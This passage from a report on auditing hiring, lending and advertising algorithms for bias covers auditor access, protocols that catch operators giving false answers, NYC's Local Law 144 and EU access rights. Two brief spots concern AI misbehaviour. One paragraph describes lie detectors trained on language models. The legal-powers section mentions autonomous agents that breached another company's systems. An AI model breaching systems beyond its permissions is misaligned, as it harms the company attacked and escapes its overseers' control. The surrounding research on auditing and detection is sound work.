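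It also could not show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. The number of drivers, passenger demand and traffic may all have changed at the same time, and no comparison group kept the old system. The drivers were volunteers from a population of about 100,000, and those with complaints may have been more likely to join.

A larger sample would allow a comparison of men and women, but drivers' own behaviour would still confound the result. Cody Cook, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues studied more than a million American Uber drivers using the company's records and found that men earned about 7% more per hour, although the pay formula did not use sex. They attributed the whole gap to experience, where drivers chose to work and how fast they drove. A future audit using access requests should therefore compare the pay offered to men and women for trips of similar length at the same time and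 place, and also report the overall gap. If women avoid some districts at night because they feel unsafe, comparing only similar trips would miss any earnings they lose as a result.

### Cost, speed and cause

| | Meta | DUO | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | At most $1,440 in advertising for the main test, plus researchers' time | A commissioned audit and work by the statistics office | Two years of research, plus long-term work by a non-profit |
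| Time to detection | Each pair took a day, and the audit appeared about two and a half years after the targets | 11 years until press reports, and almost another year until the group figures | About two years from the pricing change to publication |
| Cause | The housing label, though the inner workings remain hidden | Two criteria in the rule, but not the reason for staff choices | Not established |

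The Meta audit provided the most direct evidence of a cause because the researchers chose which advertisements got the correction. Outsiders can run such a test only if the service lets them buy or change something. A student could not have tested DUO's rule by moving house several times, and a driver cannot rerun the same trip under the old pricing.

Technical difficulty explains little of the long delay in the DUO case. The rule had three criteria, DUO had all the records, and the statistics office delivered the group figures within a year of the press reports. DUO could have requested the same figures in 2013. The lawyers' count of their clients led to the investigation because it finally addressed who the students were, even though it was much cruder than any of these audits.

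## Securing access, honest evidence and independence for auditors

An auditing algorithm is useless without access to the system or its records. But access achieves little if the auditor receives false answers or depends on the operator for its next contract.

### What each level of access shows

| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | How large the gap is on the submitted cases, and whether changing a name or postcode changes a decision | Why the gap exists, and whether customers get the same answers |
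| Scores as well as decisions | How close each refusal was to an approval | The same |
| Training data | Whether one group is scarce in the records, and whether the recorded outcomes look biased | What the model learned from them |
| Full model | How each input affects the score, on as many cases as the auditor likes | Whether the operator really uses this model, and what staff do with its output |

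Brookings compares two early audits of hiring software in which the auditors had very different levels of access. HireVue, which sells job interview software, hired the consultancy ORCAA, which examined only the documents for one assessment. Pymetrics, which tests candidates with games, gave researchers at Northeastern University its data, source code and documents. The researchers examined seven models, some picked at random, and did not tell the company beforehand what they would check. Both audits concluded that the company met the legal standard, so readers can learn little about the strength of the evidence from the verdict alone.

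More queries can help an auditor more than deeper access to a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models with known gaps between two groups. They then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Access to a model's internal layers reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the auditing network was large enough to use them. This makes sense because a gap in selection rates is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs.

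Access mattered much more when the auditor had to judge whether a reported answer was the model's real answer. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the chance that a false answer looks more suspicious than a genuine one, so 50% is no better than guessing. An auditor that saw only decisions stayed at 50% no matter how many queries it made. Access to both scores and internal layers raised the average to about 69%, a real improvement but still far too low to justify accusing an operator.

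The experiments did not cover access to training data or model weights. They suggest, however, that a regulator measuring selection rates should negotiate for more queries before seeking access to the model's internals. The regulator needs the internals to find the cause of a gap in those rates or to check the operator's honesty.

Goyal and colleagues also trained lie detectors for four language models. The detectors had a 98% success rate using one internal layer and 3,000 training replies. Even with full access, they averaged only 67% on kinds of lies missing from the training data. An auditor therefore shouldn't use such a detector to decide whether a hiring model's explanation is honest.

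### Hiding which answers count

An operator could give an auditor different results from those it gives customers. The simplest defence is to send test cases through the channel that customers use, as Imana and colleagues did with Meta's advertisements. A bank's identity checks may block such tests, and an auditor who then needs the bank's cooperation has to reveal the audit.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, designed a protocol for such announced audits. It conceals which cases the auditor will use. For the loan system, it could work like this:

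1. The auditor and the bank agree on a large file of applications, say 10,000 from each group.
2. The bank runs its model on all 20,000 and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks 1,000 applications from each group at random and fetches only those answers, using private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, the bank's computer combines it with the whole table of answers, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. The bank never learns which rows the auditor read.
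4. The auditor calculates the gap. It also compares a few answers with ones it knows to be genuine, for example because it got them earlier as an ordinary customer.

If a share f of the answers is false and the bank can't recognise the k check cases, then

chance of catching at least one false answer = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 2.5% of answers false and 50 check cases, the chance is 72%.

The protocol prevents the bank from confining false answers to the audited cases. In an ordinary audit of 2,000 applications, the bank would need at least 50 false answers to bring the 15-point gap down to a 10-point tolerance. With the hidden selection, it would need at least 500 across the file of 20,000. Both are 2.5% of the answers, but with only 500 false answers in the full file, the gap in the audited sample would still exceed the tolerance about half the time. To pass reliably, the bank would have to falsify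 more.

In the published calculations, hiding the selection roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases. With 50 check cases, it rose from 20% to 36% for credit-card records compared by sex, and from 68% to 90% for COMPAS records compared by race. However, much of this improvement comes from assuming that the operator hides half of the gap in an ordinary audit but all of it in the new one. The calculations assume all of it because, according to the formula used, a reliable pass would require hiding more than the whole gap in all seven settings. An operator willing to risk failing would falsify less, so the real improvement is probably smaller. Detection is also weak when one group is small. On a dataset where the smallest group made up 8% of cases, the chance of detection stayed below 3%.

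The protocol adds little computation. The bank has to run its model on 20,000 applications instead of 2,000, and each lookup in a table with room for a million yes-or-no answers took about a millisecond. The protocol assumes that the shared file resembles the bank's real applicants and that a regulator can make the bank take part. Letting the auditor send fully encrypted applications would remove the need for a shared file, but running a model on encrypted data is still very slow.

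### Pooling results from several auditors

Auditors who pool their counts can cover more of the population than a single auditor, but one of them may secretly work for the operator. Biswas and colleagues designed the Auditopus protocol to limit the damage a dishonest auditor can do.

The audit runs in rounds. In each round, every auditor sends the system 300 cases and shares four running totals with the others, the cases from each group and the favourable decisions in each. The applications themselves stay private. The other auditors then compare each new batch with the same auditor's earlier batches. If the most unusual figure lies S standard deviations from what those batches predict, the new batch gets a weight of

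1 / (1 + S)²

Suppose 40% of an auditor's earlier cases came from group A. The next 300 cases should include about 120 from A, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. A report of 150 would be 3.5 standard deviations above that, so it would get about a twentieth of its normal weight.

Comparing each auditor's figures with its own earlier figures is important because honest auditors may serve very different people. A charity for recent migrants will have unusual figures in every round, and a method that discards outliers would discard those figures.

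In tests on short biographies, 20 honest auditors worked alongside 1 to 19 dishonest ones. Without a defence, an unfair model passed as fair in 97% of audits. Taking the median of the auditors' rates reduced this to 24%, and Auditopus reduced it to 3%. All of Auditopus's failures involved a model with a 6.3-point gap, just over the 5-point tolerance.

The protocol doesn't guarantee these test results elsewhere. It exchanges little data, but each test used roughly 95,000 to 134,000 queries, which could be expensive with a commercial model. It also assumes that every auditor's identity is known, that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, and that the system treats auditors' queries like anyone else's. Pooling therefore doesn't replace checking the operator's honesty. An auditor's figures can also be consistent without being true, so whoever commissions the audit should rerun a sample of each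 auditor's queries.

### Proving which model made a decision

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A bank could use one to prove that the audited model is the one its customers face:

1. The bank publishes a fingerprint of its model, which would change if anyone altered the model.
2. For each test application, the bank returns the decision and a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it.
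3. The bank provides the same kind of proof for decisions about real customers.

Without the last step, the proofs cover only the audit. Proving every loan decision could take a lot of computation, so the bank might instead publish a fingerprint of each day's decision log and later prove a random sample chosen by the auditor.

Godinot and colleagues describe several research systems of this kind. Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published one in 2024 that keeps both the model and the data secret. Franzese and colleagues published another in 2025 that certifies fairness on the data a system receives while in use.

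If the cryptography is sound, the bank has practically no chance of passing off one model's decision as another's. But the bank has to cooperate and do much more computing, especially for a large model. The proofs also depend on the logged application being the one the customer sent, and they don't cover cases where staff override the model. Secure hardware, in which a chip signs a statement of which program it ran, requires less computing, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

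### How long a pass lasts

Passing an audit applies only to the version of the model the auditor tested. If a bank retrains its model every month, a yearly audit will be out of date for most of the year. The result can also go out of date when the model stays the same, because a new mix of applicants can change the selection rates.

Some updates leave the result intact. For demographic parity, only the net change in each group's selection rate matters:

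new gap = old gap + change in A's rate − change in B's rate

An update that raises the approval rate by 5 percentage points in both groups changes many decisions but leaves the loan system's gap at 15 points. An update that raises only group A's rate by 5 points widens the gap to 20. If at most 1% of decisions change in each group, the gap can move by at most 2 points. The bank can check how many decisions change by running the old and new versions on the same stored applications.

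Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose settling the question before the update. The operator tells the auditor what types of model it may switch to, and the auditor looks for models of those types that would keep the measured gap the same, within an error ε. A weak audit has to find one such model, and a strong audit has to find them all. For a weak audit of a list of M possible models, with a permitted chance of failure δ, the number of recorded decisions needed is at most on the order of

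18/ε² × ln(8M/δ)

With an error of 5 points, a 5% chance of failure and 1,000 possible models, the auditor needs about 86,000 decisions in the worst case. A million possible models would raise this only to about 136,000, so the precision required matters far more than the number of possible models. If the operator reserves the right to switch to any model, no number of decisions is enough.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method by replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. After 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was off by 0.8 points on student records and 2.3 points on COMPAS records. The COMPAS error is well above the 0.5-point tolerance they set, so an auditor would want more data before using this method to approve an update.

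Error rates can change even when selection rates stay the same. An audit certificate should therefore name the measure, the version tested and the kinds of update it covers, and any other change should require a new test.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, as CIO Dive reported. It covers software that largely makes or drives hiring and promotion decisions. Employers that use such software must have had it independently audited within the past year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in advance.

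The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate in the same comparison. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not cover age or disability.

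If the software produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss discrimination near the top. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, women are interviewed at 0.43 times the rate of men.

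The employer or the software vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules bar anyone from auditing who helped build or use the software, works for either company or has a financial interest in one, but they allow the audit fee.

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public report up to early November 2024 and found 44, which covered 116 audits and included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no report has broken the law, because the employer may use no such software or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools because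 of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one possible breach among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17.

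Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had more money and staff and was enforcing the law in its areas more aggressively. The department needs to run its own checks on hiring software, because candidates can hardly complain about a disparity they cannot see.

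### Legal powers to obtain evidence

An auditor with no legal right to evidence has to accept whatever terms the operator offers. Goyal and colleagues describe an extreme example from AI security. After OpenAI's autonomous agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An auditor of a hiring model would have no more bargaining power.

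Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, access to the documents that companies must keep under the Act. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a company broke the law, the body can ask the authority that enforces the Act to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal was to send requests for documents through that authority too. Either way, only public bodies can make these requests, so a university or a campaign group would have to persuade one of them to act. There will be fewer documents to request until the main duties for high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

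Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right of access to data, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern systemic risks, which can include discrimination. A platform may ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides. Regulators can also require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. These powers could help someone audit Meta's advertisements, but they do not cover a bank's loan model.

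A right of access still needs enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

US agencies can subpoena records, and people who sue can obtain them through the courts. But according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, companies often hand over incomplete or inconsistent information, either because they kept poor records or are withholding something. Routinely publishing data avoids some of these problems. US mortgage lenders must report data on their lending, and applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union for racial discrimination in 2023 could cite a regulator's study based on those public records.

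A lawsuit against the hiring-software company Eightfold could give candidates a new way to get evidence. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, explains that the case tests whether AI scores fall under the US law on consumer reports. If they do, candidates could gain a right to see and dispute them.

Federal agencies are less likely to demand records over a disparity alone since they retreated from disparate impact in 2026. State law is also unsettled. Colorado's 2024 AI law was meant to require companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026, and a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, will apparently apply from 1 January 2027 instead. Even the original law relied on companies' own impact assessments and did not require outside audits.

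### Paying auditors without buying the result

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when their clients can switch to another auditor. Brookings notes that academics with other sources of income conducted the more thorough of the two hiring audits. Pymetrics funded that audit through a grant, which the researchers received before they reported any results, and the researchers kept the right to publish. Brookings recommends that all auditors receive payment before they deliver results, have no other business with the company and keep their test plans secret from it.

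These rules help, but they leave the choice of auditor to the operator, so a strict auditor may still lose the next contract. It would be better for operators of high-risk systems to fund audits through a levy paid to the regulator, which would then assign the auditors. Operators then couldn't shop around for a favourable result.

Financial auditing has other safeguards that algorithm auditing lacks. Common standards limit how much an auditor can leave out, and an auditor who negligently overlooks fraud can be liable. Investors lose money when an auditor approves false accounts, so they have reason to want good auditors. Discrimination by an algorithm will rarely bankrupt the company responsible, and the people harmed are scattered and may never find out. Government supervision of auditors could make up for this, but only if the supervisor uses its powers. Brookings notes that the US board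 overseeing company auditors has made little use of its powers.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that operators with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Rotterdam and the French benefits agency had never tested their welfare models for bias, and outsiders could not have done so without their data. Requiring audits of all operators also protects careful ones from competitors who save money by not testing.

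Auditors can usually measure a gap in selection rates with good test cases and the model's answers, without seeing the model itself. Companies often object that audits would expose trade secrets, but an auditor who does need the model can inspect it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the findings. The objection is stronger against unlimited queries, because a competitor could use enough answers to copy a model, so a regulator should restrict who may send queries and how they may use the results.

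Privacy is a harder problem because a useful audit often needs data on ethnicity or disability. Other countries could copy the arrangement in the DUO case, where the auditors received only totals from the statistics office, but a private company would need a legal basis for sending its records to a statistics office.

The cost of an audit depends on what the auditor has to prove. Testing Meta's advertising correction was cheap, while studying Uber's pay took years. A small employer could share an audit with others that use the same software, although pooled figures can hide a disparity at a single employer. Some employers may respond by abandoning their software, as happened in New York, so a duty to measure outcomes should also cover the human decisions that replace the software's.

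The most serious objection is that a weak audit can be worse than none because it certifies a discriminatory system. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing". One of its examples is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned and published in 2020. The auditors' 89-page report was critical, but nothing obliged Facebook to follow it, and the company said it would not make every change the auditors called for. According to Brookings, HireVue misrepresented its audit in a press release and required people to accept a nondisclosure agreement before reading the report.

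Lawmakers can make this kind of publicity less useful by requiring every summary to state which version of the system the auditor tested, whose applications the auditor used, what access the auditor had, and the size of the gap and its margin of error. The operator should have to respond to each finding by a fixed date, and the regulator should repeat a random sample of audits. Passing an audit should not protect the operator in court, because an applicant may have evidence of discrimination that the auditor never tested for.
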